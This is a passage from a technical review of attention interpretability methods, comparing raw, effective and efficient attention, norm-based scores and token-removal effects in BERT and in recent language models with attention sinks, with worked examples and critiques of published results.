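The close match indicates that the reported distance does ignore which token receives each weight. Under such a measure, the distance between full attention to the first word and full attention to the last word is zero, so a small distance between the original and adversarial weights does not show that both fall on the same tokens.

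When Naim and Asher replaced the weights with their complements, predictions changed by a Wasserstein distance of 0.06 to 0.18. They present this as confirming that different efficient weights lead to different predictions. For fixed hidden states, different efficient weights always give different averages, but different averages can still lead to the same prediction.

The replacement weights are also far from any softmax output. For a 179-token review, they sum to 178 instead of 1, so the final layer receives a vector on a very different scale. Dividing them by 178 would restore the sum to 1 and make them almost uniform. *Attention is not not Explanation* found that classifiers trained with uniform weights lost at most 0.023 in F1 score on these four datasets. An intervention with valid weights might therefore change few predictions, although replacing the weights in a trained model differs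 from training with uniform weights.

### The shortest row without negative weights

Brunner and colleagues also mention a definition that would rule out negative weights, but they don't develop it, so the details here are derivations. One could choose the shortest row that gives the head's output and lies in the probability simplex, the set of all rows whose entries are nonnegative and sum to one. Such a row always exists, because the raw weights lie in the simplex and give that output, and it is unique.

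If the efficient weights contain no negative numbers, they are already the shortest row in the simplex with the same output. Otherwise, finding that row requires solving an optimization problem. For (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the shortest such row is (0.97, 0.03, 0). Setting the negative efficient weight to zero and rescaling the others would instead give (0.711, 0.289, 0), which changes the output from 0.03 to 0.289.

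| Method | Raw weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Raw weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective attention | (0, 0.12, 0.24) | (0, 0.006, 0.012) |
| Efficient attention | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) | (0.818, 0.333, −0.152) |
| Shortest row in the simplex | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) | (0.97, 0.03, 0) |

For the concentrated row, the simplex version is much closer to the raw weights than either projection is, because every row in the simplex with this output puts at least 97% of its weight on the first token. A value bias doesn't affect the simplex version, for the same reason it doesn't affect efficient attention.

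Finding the shortest row in the simplex takes more computation because it is not a linear projection, so one matrix can't serve for all the rows. For a 512-token text, BERT-base has 144 × 512 = 73,728 attention rows, and each would need its own optimization, whereas effective and efficient attention need only 144 matrix decompositions. The average of two rows' efficient weights also equals the efficient weights of their average, which is generally not true in the simplex. For example, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and its mirror image (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) become (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0, 0.03, 0.97), which average to (0.485, 0.03, 0.485). Averaging the raw rows first gives an output of 1, for which the shortest row is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

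Brunner and colleagues' objection that the shortest row is hard to interpret also applies here, since another reasonable criterion gives different weights. One could choose the row with the highest entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. For the raw weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), that row is about (0.554, 0.292, 0.154). It reproduces the output and sums to one. For any softmax row, this criterion also gives strictly positive weights, as Naim and Asher wanted. But the highest-entropy row is still only one of many that give the same output.

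## What the projected patterns showed in BERT

Two studies of BERT found that separator tokens get much less effective attention than raw attention. Brunner and colleagues observed this on Wikipedia texts, and Sun and Marasović on four of five language-understanding tasks. Both studies also suggest that removing the null component makes linguistic relations easier to see. The evidence for this is weaker, because the projection can create similar patterns by itself and because Sun and Marasović's maps may have included padding. The studies differ on whether the classification token loses its weight.

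### Raw and effective attention on Wikipedia texts

Brunner and colleagues used the pretrained BERT-base model and Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, taken from an earlier study of BERT's raw attention, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark and colleagues, 2019). For each passage, they computed the Pearson correlation between raw and effective attention. The correlation was 1 for passages of fewer than 64 tokens and fell as the passages got longer. They conclude that more of the raw attention becomes irrelevant to the output as the null space grows.

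This decline would occur even if the heads had no tendency to put weight in the null space. If a head attends to a single token, the correlation between its raw and effective rows is roughly the square root of that token's effective weight. With a value matrix of rank 64, that weight averages 0.67 in a 96-token text and 0.5 in a 128-token text, so the correlations should be about 0.82 and 0.71. Brunner and colleagues don't compare their results with such a baseline, so the plot confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether BERT's heads lose more weight than would be expected from dimension alone.

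Clark and colleagues had found that raw attention favors the classification token in early layers, separators in the middle layers, and periods and commas in the deepest layers. They also proposed, based on an analysis of gradients, that a head attends to separators when its function doesn't apply to the input. When Brunner and colleagues averaged each head's effective attention over the same types of tokens, the separator peak in the middle layers disappeared, and so did a sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12. Periods and commas still generally received more effective attention than classification or separator tokens.

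Text length alone doesn't explain the disappearance of the separator peak. In a 128-token text, a token keeps about half of its weight on average, which would lower the peak but not remove it. An effective weight is zero when the token's value vector is zero, so short value vectors at the separators are a likely cause. Brunner and colleagues didn't measure the vectors' lengths, but the gradient results of Clark and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

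### Two examples of word relations

Brunner and colleagues also examine one head in layer 4 on a passage about the children of military families. Most of its raw attention is on the special classification and separator tokens or near the diagonal of the heatmap, where tokens attend to themselves and their neighbors. The effective weights are more uniform, and the weight on the special tokens disappears. The largest effective weight away from the diagonal links the verb "make", in "might make them less likely", to another "them" 48 positions away, in the opening sentence.

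Brunner and colleagues find this link interesting because both occurrences of "them" refer to the subject of the passage. But they warn that "one should not extrapolate too much from a single observation" and present the example only as a proof of concept.

The projection itself could have created this link. Another "them" comes directly after "make", so a head that attends to neighboring tokens would give weight to that one. Tokens with equal value vectors get equal effective weights, so if the two occurrences of "them" have nearly the same value vector, the projection could move some of the weight from the near one to the distant one. Their vectors differ somewhat because of their positions and contexts, but Brunner and colleagues' other experiments show that BERT's token vectors stay close to the input embeddings up to layer 4. The raw weight from "make" to the distant "them" would help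 decide this, because a weight close to zero would mean that the head took almost nothing from that token.

Sun and Marasović compare raw and effective attention in one head, on a text from a task about whether one sentence implies another. Raw attention highlights a separator, while effective attention highlights every mention of "antibiotics", a noun that the adjective "new" modifies in the text. They present this as an example of how effective attention can bring out linguistic features. But the projection could highlight every mention even if the head had attended to only one of them.

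### Classifying patterns on five tasks

Sun and Marasović wanted to know whether the separator result holds more generally. They trained BERT-base on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding benchmarks:

- RTE asks whether one text implies another (2,500 training examples).
- MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases (3,700).
- QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (105,000).
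- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (67,000).
- STS-B asks how similar two sentences are (7,000).

The models were trained with ordinary attention for three epochs on sequences of up to 128 tokens, and effective attention was computed only at test time.

To compare the heatmaps, they used the five classes of attention map from *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). A vertical map has stripes because most tokens attend to the same few tokens, usually the classification token and the separators. In a diagonal map, tokens attend to the previous or next token. A third class combines vertical and diagonal patterns. In a block map, tokens attend to their own sentence. All other maps are heterogeneous, and Kovaleva and colleagues consider these the most likely to contain interesting linguistic information.

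Kovaleva and colleagues labeled about 400 raw attention maps by hand and trained a small image classifier on them, which reached an F1 score of 0.86 out of a possible 1. Sun and Marasović applied the same classifier to the raw and effective versions of 1,000 randomly sampled maps. The table shows the percentage of maps in each class, with raw attention before the arrow and effective attention after it.

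| Task | Vertical | Vertical and diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9 → 11.5 | 15.2 → 2.8 | 7.4 → 12.8 | 4.5 → 32.6 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
| MRPC | 31.8 → 13.0 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| QNLI | 27.9 → 5.1 | 15.2 → 3.4 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 4.7 → 29.3 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
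| STS-B | 35.5 → 13.6 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 50.4 → 39.4 |

Vertical maps became less common on every task, which agrees with Brunner and colleagues' result for separators. On the four tasks with two texts per input, block maps became about six to nine times as common. Sun and Marasović associate block maps with features of the task, so they conclude that effective attention is better suited to finding what a model has learned for that task.

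The table doesn't fully match their description. They say block patterns increased, but on SST-2 the block share fell from 38.5% to 33.8%. They also say the heterogeneous share did not change notably, but on STS-B it fell by 11 percentage points.

The raw figures for RTE and QNLI are identical in four of the five classes and differ by only 0.2 points in the fifth. Such a close match is very unlikely for two tasks with different texts and separately trained models. The QNLI figures also add up to 100.3%, and rounding five numbers to one decimal place can't produce an error that large. Most likely, someone copied RTE's figures into the QNLI row by mistake. If so, the true raw percentages for QNLI are unknown, and the table supports a comparison on only four tasks.

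### A classifier trained on raw attention

The classifier was trained only on raw attention maps, which never contain the negative numbers found in effective maps. Sun and Marasović didn't label any effective maps by hand, so they don't know how often the classifier labels them correctly. A change in the percentages could mean that the maps have different patterns or that the classifier makes different mistakes.

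In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) applied the same five classes more carefully to another kind of map, in which the weights are multiplied by the lengths of the transformed vectors. They labeled 600 of these maps by hand. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.74 on them, compared with 0.81 on raw maps, so the new maps were harder to classify even with suitable training data.

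Prasanna and colleagues found fewer block patterns in the new maps than in the raw ones, and they suspect the classifier now labeled maps that had shown block patterns as heterogeneous. Diagonal patterns became more common at the expense of the combined class. Sun and Marasović found an increase in block patterns, but the two results don't conflict because the two kinds of maps measure different things. Prasanna and colleagues' result shows that reducing the weight on special tokens doesn't generally increase block patterns.

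The SST-2 results give another reason to doubt the block class. Each SST-2 input is a single sentence, so its map cannot show two separate blocks, yet the classifier labeled 38.5% of the raw maps as blocks. Prasanna and colleagues describe the block pattern as uniform attention over a sentence, which in a one-sentence text means nearly uniform attention over the whole input. The classifier may therefore label any sufficiently flat map as a block. For longer texts, effective maps are flatter than raw ones even if the heads attend just as sharply, so their flatness could account for some of the new block labels.

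### Evidence that the maps included padding

If Sun and Marasović removed the padding, the projection could have changed the attention weights only for texts longer than 64 tokens, unless some shorter texts had linearly dependent value vectors. Many of their texts were probably shorter, since those in the MRPC development set average 58 tokens. If they kept the padding, the projection could have changed the weights for shorter texts too.

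The published percentages can be used to estimate how many MRPC texts would have to be long (more than 64 tokens). Maps with vertical stripes, alone or with a diagonal, fell from 46.7% to 16.6%, a drop of 30.1 points. If such maps are equally common in short and long texts, and the projection removed the stripes from every long text, then at least 30.1/46.7, or 64%, of the texts must have been long. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 58 tokens, unless the test set that Sun and Marasović used has much longer texts than the development set.

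The changes on SST-2 are even harder to explain without padding. SST-2 comes from the Stanford sentiment data, whose sentences average only about 19 tokens, so raw and effective attention should be the same for nearly all of them. But the percentages imply that at least 7.7% of the maps changed class. Chance differences between two samples are unlikely to explain this. If Sun and Marasović drew 1,000 maps for each version, the increase in diagonal maps from 6.1% to 11.5% would be more than four standard errors.

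These estimates suggest that the maps included padding, but they don't prove it, and the paper does not mention padding. A programming error or an unsuitable threshold for the singular values could also have changed the maps of short texts. Repeating the analysis on unpadded texts, with separate results for texts longer than 64 tokens, would show how much of the change remains.

If the maps included padding, the padding may have created some of the block patterns. All padding tokens start from the same word vector, so their value vectors are probably similar, and the projection would tend to give them similar weights. The effective map would then have a fairly uniform area for the padding next to the area for the real text.

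### Block patterns from similar value vectors

Even without padding, block patterns might arise because tokens in the same sentence have similar value vectors. This is plausible because BERT adds the same learned sentence vector to the embedding of every token in a sentence, but no study has tested it.

As an extreme case, suppose an input has two sentences, each with two words and a separator. Every token in sentence A has the value vector (1, 0), and every token in sentence B has (0, 1). In one head, each token attends almost entirely to the separator at the end of its own sentence.

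| Attending token | Weights | Sentence A: word, word, separator | Sentence B: word, word, separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in A | Raw | 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 |
| Word in A | Effective | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 |
| Word in B | Raw | 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 |
| Word in B | Effective | 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |

The raw map has a stripe at each separator, while the effective map has two clear blocks. The projection keeps the total weight on each sentence and spreads it evenly over the sentence's tokens. Someone who saw only the effective map might conclude that words gather information from all the words in their sentence, although the head's raw weight on each of those words was 0.05 or less.

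In BERT, value vectors have 64 numbers and also differ from word to word, so the blocks would be much fainter. If the numbers encode sentence membership along with other properties, the projection still preserves the total weight on each sentence but doesn't spread it evenly. A separator with an unusual value vector would keep most of its weight. It would therefore take an experiment to find out whether the effect is strong enough to change a classifier's label.

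One test would be to replace the raw attention with artificial rows that attend only to separators, project them using BERT's real value vectors, and classify the resulting maps. If many were classified as blocks, the value vectors would be enough to explain the pattern.

*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) provides evidence that some blocks are real. It uses gradients to measure how much each input token contributes to a token's vector in a given layer. In the resulting maps, vertical and diagonal patterns faded, but block patterns stayed visible, only up to the fourth layer. This indicates that early layers combine information mainly within sentences. But it also means that tokens in the same sentence share context, which could make their value vectors more alike. Sun and Marasović don't report their percentages by layer, so their results don't show whether the new blocks also occur mainly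 in the early layers.

### Separators, punctuation and words

Sun and Marasović also examined the final layer's attention from the classification token, whose vector the model uses to make its prediction. They compared the weights on separators, punctuation, nouns, verbs and pronouns, averaged over each test set. In raw attention, the separator was one of the two most heavily weighted types on every task except QNLI. In effective attention, it remained one of the top two only on SST-2. Punctuation also received less weight, while nouns, verbs and pronouns appeared to receive more.

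Brunner and colleagues also found a decrease for separators, using different texts and a model with no task-specific training. This makes the decrease the best-supported result of the two studies, although padding could have affected its size.

The gain for words is less certain because of how Sun and Marasović measured it. When a text contained several tokens of one type, they used only the largest weight, which favors common types when the weights are noisy. If a head puts all its weight on one token in a 128-token text and that token keeps half of it after projection, the other tokens typically have effective weights around 0.04 above or below zero. The largest of ten such weights would be about 0.07, even though the head gave none of the ten tokens any attention weight. Nouns could therefore appear to gain weight just because a text has many.

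Taking the largest weight could also exaggerate the decrease for separators. An input with two sentences has two separators. If their value vectors are similar, the projection would divide weight between them, so the larger weight would fall even if the total stayed the same. SST-2, the task where the separator stayed dominant, has only one separator per input. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, since SST-2 also has the shortest texts. Reporting each token type's total weight as well as its maximum would remove both ambiguities.

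### The disagreement over the classification token

Brunner and colleagues wrote that the weights on the classification token and the separators vanished in their layer-4 example. They found the missing weight in the null component. Sun and Marasović found that the classification token received similar raw and effective attention. They first saw this in the final layer, in the token's attention to itself. To check that this was not a special case, they also plotted the attention the token received from all other tokens, in every layer and head, and again saw no difference.

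The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Brunner and colleagues' claim concerns one head and one passage, whereas Sun and Marasović averaged over whole test sets. A few heads could lose all their weight on the classification token without changing the overall pattern much. The two studies also used different models. Brunner and colleagues used BERT as Google released it, while Sun and Marasović used versions trained to make a prediction from the classification token's vector. This training could have changed the token's value vectors.

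Sun and Marasović's evidence also consists of heatmaps without numerical averages, and the heatmaps use different color scales. The scale for raw attention runs from 0 to 1, while the scale for effective attention runs from the smallest to the largest effective weight found on the task. The same shade can therefore stand for different weights, and a moderate decrease would be easy to miss.

They suggest that separators are a feature of pretraining, while the classification token matters only for the later task. This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT also learns during pretraining to predict from the classification token whether one sentence follows another, as Brunner and colleagues note.

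Other evidence supports Brunner and colleagues, at least for the pretrained model. *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, which accounts for the lengths of the weighted vectors, found that the classification token contributes little on Wikipedia texts. Sun and Marasović acknowledge that this differs from their own result. Computing numerical averages for the pretrained and task-trained models on the same unpadded texts would show whether the training, the texts or the method of comparison caused the disagreement.

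### Changes during task training

Sun and Marasović also asked which layers change most when BERT learns a task. Kovaleva and colleagues had answered this for raw attention by computing the cosine similarity between each head's weights before and after training. They found that the last two layers changed the most on every task except QQP, a set of question pairs that Sun and Marasović left out to save computation. Sun and Marasović reached the same conclusion using effective attention.

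They consider this further evidence that effective attention contains the features relevant to the task. But if raw and effective attention give the same answer, the comparison provides no reason to prefer either. The agreement was also not guaranteed, because training changes the value vectors and therefore the null space. A head's effective attention can change while its raw attention stays the same, and its raw attention can change in ways that don't affect the output. The result shows that the broad pattern across layers holds for both kinds of weights, but it can't distinguish changes in what a head attends to from changes in its value vectors.

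### Later uses of effective attention

Both studies used BERT-base, a model from 2018, on English texts of at most 128 tokens. The most recent work building on effective attention that a limited literature search found was by Naim and Asher in 2024, who experimented with recurrent networks. The search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that applied the method to decoder models, the GPT-type models that generate text.

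Recent studies of attention use measures other than effective attention. *The geometry of BERT* (2025) still interprets vertical and diagonal patterns in BERT's raw attention maps. It treats a vertical pattern as a possible sign of direction towards a classifying token, but this interpretation would need checking for any vertical pattern that the projection removes.

*AttnTrace* (2025) uses raw attention to find the parts of a prompt that influenced a language model's answer, such as malicious instructions inserted by an attacker. It starts from a baseline that averages the attention weights on each input token over all heads, layers and answer tokens. A token with a high average may still have contributed little to the head outputs, which is the problem effective attention was meant to address.

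*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studies how a large language model ends a sentence at a requested length. For each head in layer 18, it measures the norm of the vector that the head passes from the token naming the unit of length to each later token, rather than the raw attention weight. Of the three heads that stood out, one was most active early in the sentence, another in the middle, and the third near the target length. This measure needs no projection and works the same way for texts of any length.

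Effective attention is less convenient for models with a causal mask, because each row needs its own projection and the weights get smaller in long texts.

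## Checking effective attention against value size and token removal

Effective attention removes the part of the weights that cancels out, but it can ignore large differences in the lengths of the value vectors. Norm-based analysis accounts for length by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Both methods can still give a score of zero to the token whose removal would change the head's output most. This can happen with attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention but add little to the output. Attention sinks are common in recent language models.

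### Multiplying weights by vector lengths

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed norm-based analysis in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They write the head's contribution to the residual stream as a sum with one term per token,

a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ,

where fⱼ is token j's value vector, including any bias, multiplied by the head's block of the output matrix. A token's score is the length (norm) of its term, ‖aⱼfⱼ‖. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2 and raw weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the scores are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, if we leave out the output matrix. Each score is the amount by which the head's contribution would change if that token's vector became zero and all the weights stayed the same.

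The paper tested this on BERT-base with 992 Wikipedia passages, averaging 122 tokens, from the collection Brunner and colleagues used. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths averaged 22% of their mean. For ordinary words, length was almost unrelated to attention weight, but separators tended to have shorter vectors where they received more attention.

| Token type | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
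|---|---|
| Separators | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

As a result, all three special types generally contributed little despite their large weights. The authors take this as support for the idea that BERT attends to a separator when a head has no information to collect.

Common words also tend to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its average vector length was 0.75, and still 0.69 without the special tokens and punctuation. The corresponding correlations for attention weight were only 0.06 and 0.28, so a map of raw weights hardly shows that common words contribute less in BERT.

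A second experiment used attention in German-to-English translation models to guess which German word corresponds to each English word, and compared the guesses with human judgments. In the better of two settings, the error rate averaged over layers was 68.5% with raw weights and 60.4% with norms. In the best layer, it was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with norms. GIZA++, a dedicated alignment program, reached 21.0%. One reason norms did better was that the end-of-sentence token received large weights but had short vectors. Agreement with human alignments doesn't prove that the norms describe the model's computation correctly, but the BERT studies include no comparable test of effective attention against human annotations.

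Goro Kobayashi and colleagues later extended the analysis to the residual connection, which carries a token's existing vector forward, and to layer normalization. They found that mixing between tokens affects the intermediate vectors of BERT-like models less than previously assumed. A token can therefore dominate a head's output and still have little effect on the layer's output vector. Kobayashi presented this work and a further extension to feed-forward networks in a talk at the NLP Colloquium (2024).

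### Where effective attention and norms disagree

Suppose a text has two tokens with value vectors (0.001, 0) and (0, 1), and a head gives them weights 0.9 and 0.1. The vectors are linearly independent, so the left null space contains only zero and the effective weights are also 0.9 and 0.1. The first token is therefore nine times as important as the second when measured by effective weight. But the weighted value vectors have lengths 0.0009 and 0.1, which makes the second token about 111 times as important when measured by length.

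This is because effective attention depends only on the column space of the value matrix. Stretching the first coordinate a thousandfold would turn the value vectors into (1, 0) and (0, 1) without changing this space. The effective weights would stay the same, but the first token's contribution would grow from 0.0009 to 0.9. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* makes the related objection that effective attention captures only a "binary effect", in which a weight either cancels or doesn't.

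In longer texts, however, tokens with short value vectors tend to lose their effective weight. A short derivation, which is not from the papers cited here, shows how quickly. Suppose a head puts all its weight on one token, whose effective weight is h. If the other tokens' value vectors span the whole space, then h/(1 − h) is proportional to the square of the length of the token's value vector, as long as that vector's direction is fixed. The table applies this to 64-dimensional value vectors, starting from the average effective weight, 64/n, and then making the attended token's vector ten times shorter.

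| Tokens in the text | Effective weight, typical vector | Effective weight, vector one-tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 66 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 512 | 0.125 | 0.001 |

A norm-based score would fall to one-tenth at every text length. Effective attention is unaffected by the difference at 64 tokens, but at 128 tokens it reduces the weight much more than a norm-based score would.

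Separators tend to have short value vectors where their attention weights are large. This makes it more likely that short value vectors made the separator peak disappear in Brunner and colleagues' results. Neither paper tested this explanation directly, but one could do so by plotting each separator's effective weight against the length of its value vector within a single head.

A short value vector is an exception if no other value vector points in its direction. If we added a hundred tokens with value (0, 1) to the two-token example and kept the first token's raw weight at 0.9, its effective weight would also stay at 0.9. The effect therefore depends on direction as well as length. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* suggested a more formal comparison of the two methods, partly because norms can be calculated without a computationally intensive matrix decomposition. The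 algebra here is part of that comparison and shows that neither score can be calculated from the other.

### Attention sinks in recent language models

In many language models that process text from left to right, heads put much of their attention on the first token, regardless of that token's meaning. The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Putting this weight on a token with a short value vector has little effect on the output.

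Several results support this explanation. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that a modified softmax whose weights can sum to less than one reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a model must respond only at certain trigger positions. It proves that a single softmax layer can make its error approach zero only if it puts nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token at every non-trigger position. A layer that uses ReLU instead of softmax, so that its weights need not sum to one, can solve the task without a sink.

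In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured the value vectors in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, released in 2023 and 2024. They divided the length of the first token's value vector by the median length in the same head. The median ratio was small but not zero, between 0.05 and 0.30 in every model.

The sink's vector also points in an unusual direction. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The median cosine was about −0.1 to −0.2 between the sink and other tokens, compared with about 0.1 between two ordinary tokens in Llama and Mistral and 0.4 in Gemma. Mudarisov and colleagues conclude that the sink subtracts a little from what the other tokens contribute and is therefore not "a pure no-op".

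A short value vector can contribute substantially to the output if its attention weight is large. Suppose a sink token has weight 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while 100 other tokens share the remaining 0.2 equally and have value vectors of length 1. The sink's contribution has length 0.08, compared with 0.002 for each of the others. If every pair of those 100 vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.1, their combined contribution has length of about 0.066, so the sink contributes more than all of them together.

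Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink can often have a larger product of attention weight and value length than any other individual token. For each head, they recorded which token had the largest product. This was most often the sink in about 51% of heads in Gemma-7B and 60% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the other three models, about half or more of the heads had no favored position. A sink's short value vector therefore doesn't guarantee a low norm-based score.

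In a left-to-right model, a marker that begins every text attends only to itself, so its value vector is the same for every text in a given layer and head. That vector carries no information about the text, but the attention weight on the marker can vary from token to token, so the sink contributes a fixed vector multiplied by that weight.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways that some newer models handle unneeded attention. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, adds a learned term to the softmax's denominator. This term takes up weight but has no value vector, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than one. Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba, multiplies each head's output by a separately computed factor between zero and one. Neither mechanism appears in the value matrix, so effective attention cannot reveal it.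 Fu and colleagues add that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, even though that model has a learned sink term.

### When a head that attends to a sink is inactive

A head's output can't be longer than the weighted average of its value vectors' lengths. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this bound to argue that a head attending mainly to tokens with short value vectors leaves the existing token vectors almost unchanged. The argument is sound when the remaining weight is also small. But a large weight on a sink doesn't by itself show that the output is small. In the example above, the weight of 0.2 on the other tokens, or the sink's own contribution, could matter to later layers.

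Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested several criteria for identifying inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each text, they set the outputs of the heads selected by a criterion to zero, and they measured the resulting accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then counted how many heads each criterion could select while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

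| Model | Heads selected by first-token weight | Heads selected by the best other criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The best criterion in eight of the models was the average length of the head's output, relative to other heads in the same layer. The last column somewhat favors the alternatives because it uses the best of 11 criteria for each model, chosen after the test. The difference is still large in most models, which indicates that output size is a better way to find inactive heads than attention weights, which miss many of them and wrongly select some heads that matter.

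In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) removed individual heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes video, sound and text together, and tested the model on questions designed to reveal hallucinations. Removing a head with an average sink weight of 0.76 improved the combined score by 1.36%, while removing another with a sink weight of 0.78 lowered it by 3.91%. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, but removing heads with nearly the same sink weight can clearly have different effects.

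A head can also be inactive on one text and active on another. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* describes a head in Llama 2-7B that, according to earlier research, attends to varied tokens in code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text. High sink attention in such a head shows at most that the head was mostly inactive on that text. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates "computationally active" sinks, which have large value vectors, from sinks that have little influence on the output.

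### Removing a token and rescaling the other weights

The norm-based score measures how much the head's output would change if a token's value vector became zero. An alternative is to measure the change when the head can't attend to the token at all. Setting the token's attention score to minus infinity gives it a weight of zero, and the softmax then scales up the other weights so that they still sum to one.

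In the three-token example, the first token has value 0 and weight 0.6, so setting its value to zero changes nothing. Removing the token has the largest effect of the three removals, because the other two weights rise from 0.2 to 0.5 each and the output rises from 0.6 to 0.5·1 + 0.5·2 = 1.5. Removing the second token lowers the output to 0.5, and removing the third lowers it to 0.25.

| Measure | Value 0, weight 0.6 | Value 1, weight 0.2 | Value 2, weight 0.2 |
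|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effective weight | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Norm | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Change in output after removal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Fu and colleagues provide a formula that explains the result. If a sink's value is zero, the head output is

(1 − sink weight) × (weighted average of the other tokens' values).

Here this is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Attention to the sink reduces the contribution of every other token by the same factor. If a zero-valued sink has a weight of 0.9, removing it would make the output ten times as long without changing its direction. Fu and colleagues therefore treat this factor as a gate that controls how strongly each head contributes. Neither effective attention nor norms measure this role, because both include only what the sink's own value vector adds.

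The two-token example leads to the same conclusion. The first token contributes only 0.0009, but removing it changes the output from (0.0009, 0.1) to (0, 1), a distance of about 0.9. Removing the second token changes the output by only 0.1. In this case, the raw and effective weights rank the tokens in the same order as removal does, and the norms rank them in the opposite order.

For any token with weight less than one, the size of the change is

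aⱼ/(1 − aⱼ) × ‖o − vⱼ‖.

This follows from subtracting the token's contribution and dividing the rest by 1 − aⱼ. One can compute the removal effect for every token from the stored weights and values, without running the model again. The effect doesn't depend on a value bias, because adding the same vector to every value changes o and vⱼ equally. Norms do depend on the bias, so subtracting 1 from every value in the three-token example changes the norms from (0, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.6, 0, 0.2) but leaves the removal effects at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.35.

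Gradients can understate the effect of removing a sink token. As token j's attention score changes, the output changes at a rate of aⱼ‖o − vⱼ‖. Removing the token changes the output by 1/(1 − aⱼ) times that amount, or 100 times when the weight is 0.99. Small gradients for attention to separators in BERT therefore don't show that a head would work equally well without those tokens.

Experiments on whole models show a similar contrast. Fu and colleagues report that setting the first token's value vector to zero reduces performance only slightly. Yoo and colleagues instead suppressed attention to the sink by setting the largest entry of its key to zero, and accuracy fell in both models they tested.

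| Model | Test | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with sink attention suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVUT | 65.79 | 61.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | DailyOmni | 54.14 | 48.62 |
| SALMONN2+ | DailyOmni | 51.71 | 37.76 |

Yoo and colleagues conclude that the sink's key carries meaningful information. The drop in accuracy could also occur because suppressing the sink increased the other tokens' contributions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Fu and colleagues used different models. One could test this by suppressing the sink, multiplying each head's output by its original factor of one minus the sink weight, and checking whether accuracy recovers.

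The removal test can miss a token whose value the others can replace. For example, with the earlier weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) on the same three values, removing the second token leaves (0.5, 0, 0.5), which gives the same output. Removal has no effect even though the token supplied 98% of the weight and nearly all of the norm. The same happens if two tokens with equal values share all the attention. Removing both would show their joint effect, if the head has other tokens to attend to.

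### Comparing the four measures on one head

Since each measure has different blind spots, it is useful to compare their rankings for the same head, text and attending token:

1. Save the head's attention row, value vectors and output. Leave out padding and, in a left-to-right model, all later tokens.
2. Compute the effective weights and rank the tokens by their absolute size, since some may be negative.
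3. Multiply the value vectors by the head's block of the output matrix, and compute each token's norm-based score.
4. Compute the effect of removing each token with the formula above, using the transformed vectors and output so that the results are comparable with the norms.
5. Compare the highest-ranked tokens, and look at the actual scores before interpreting a change in rank, because two nearly equal scores can easily swap places.

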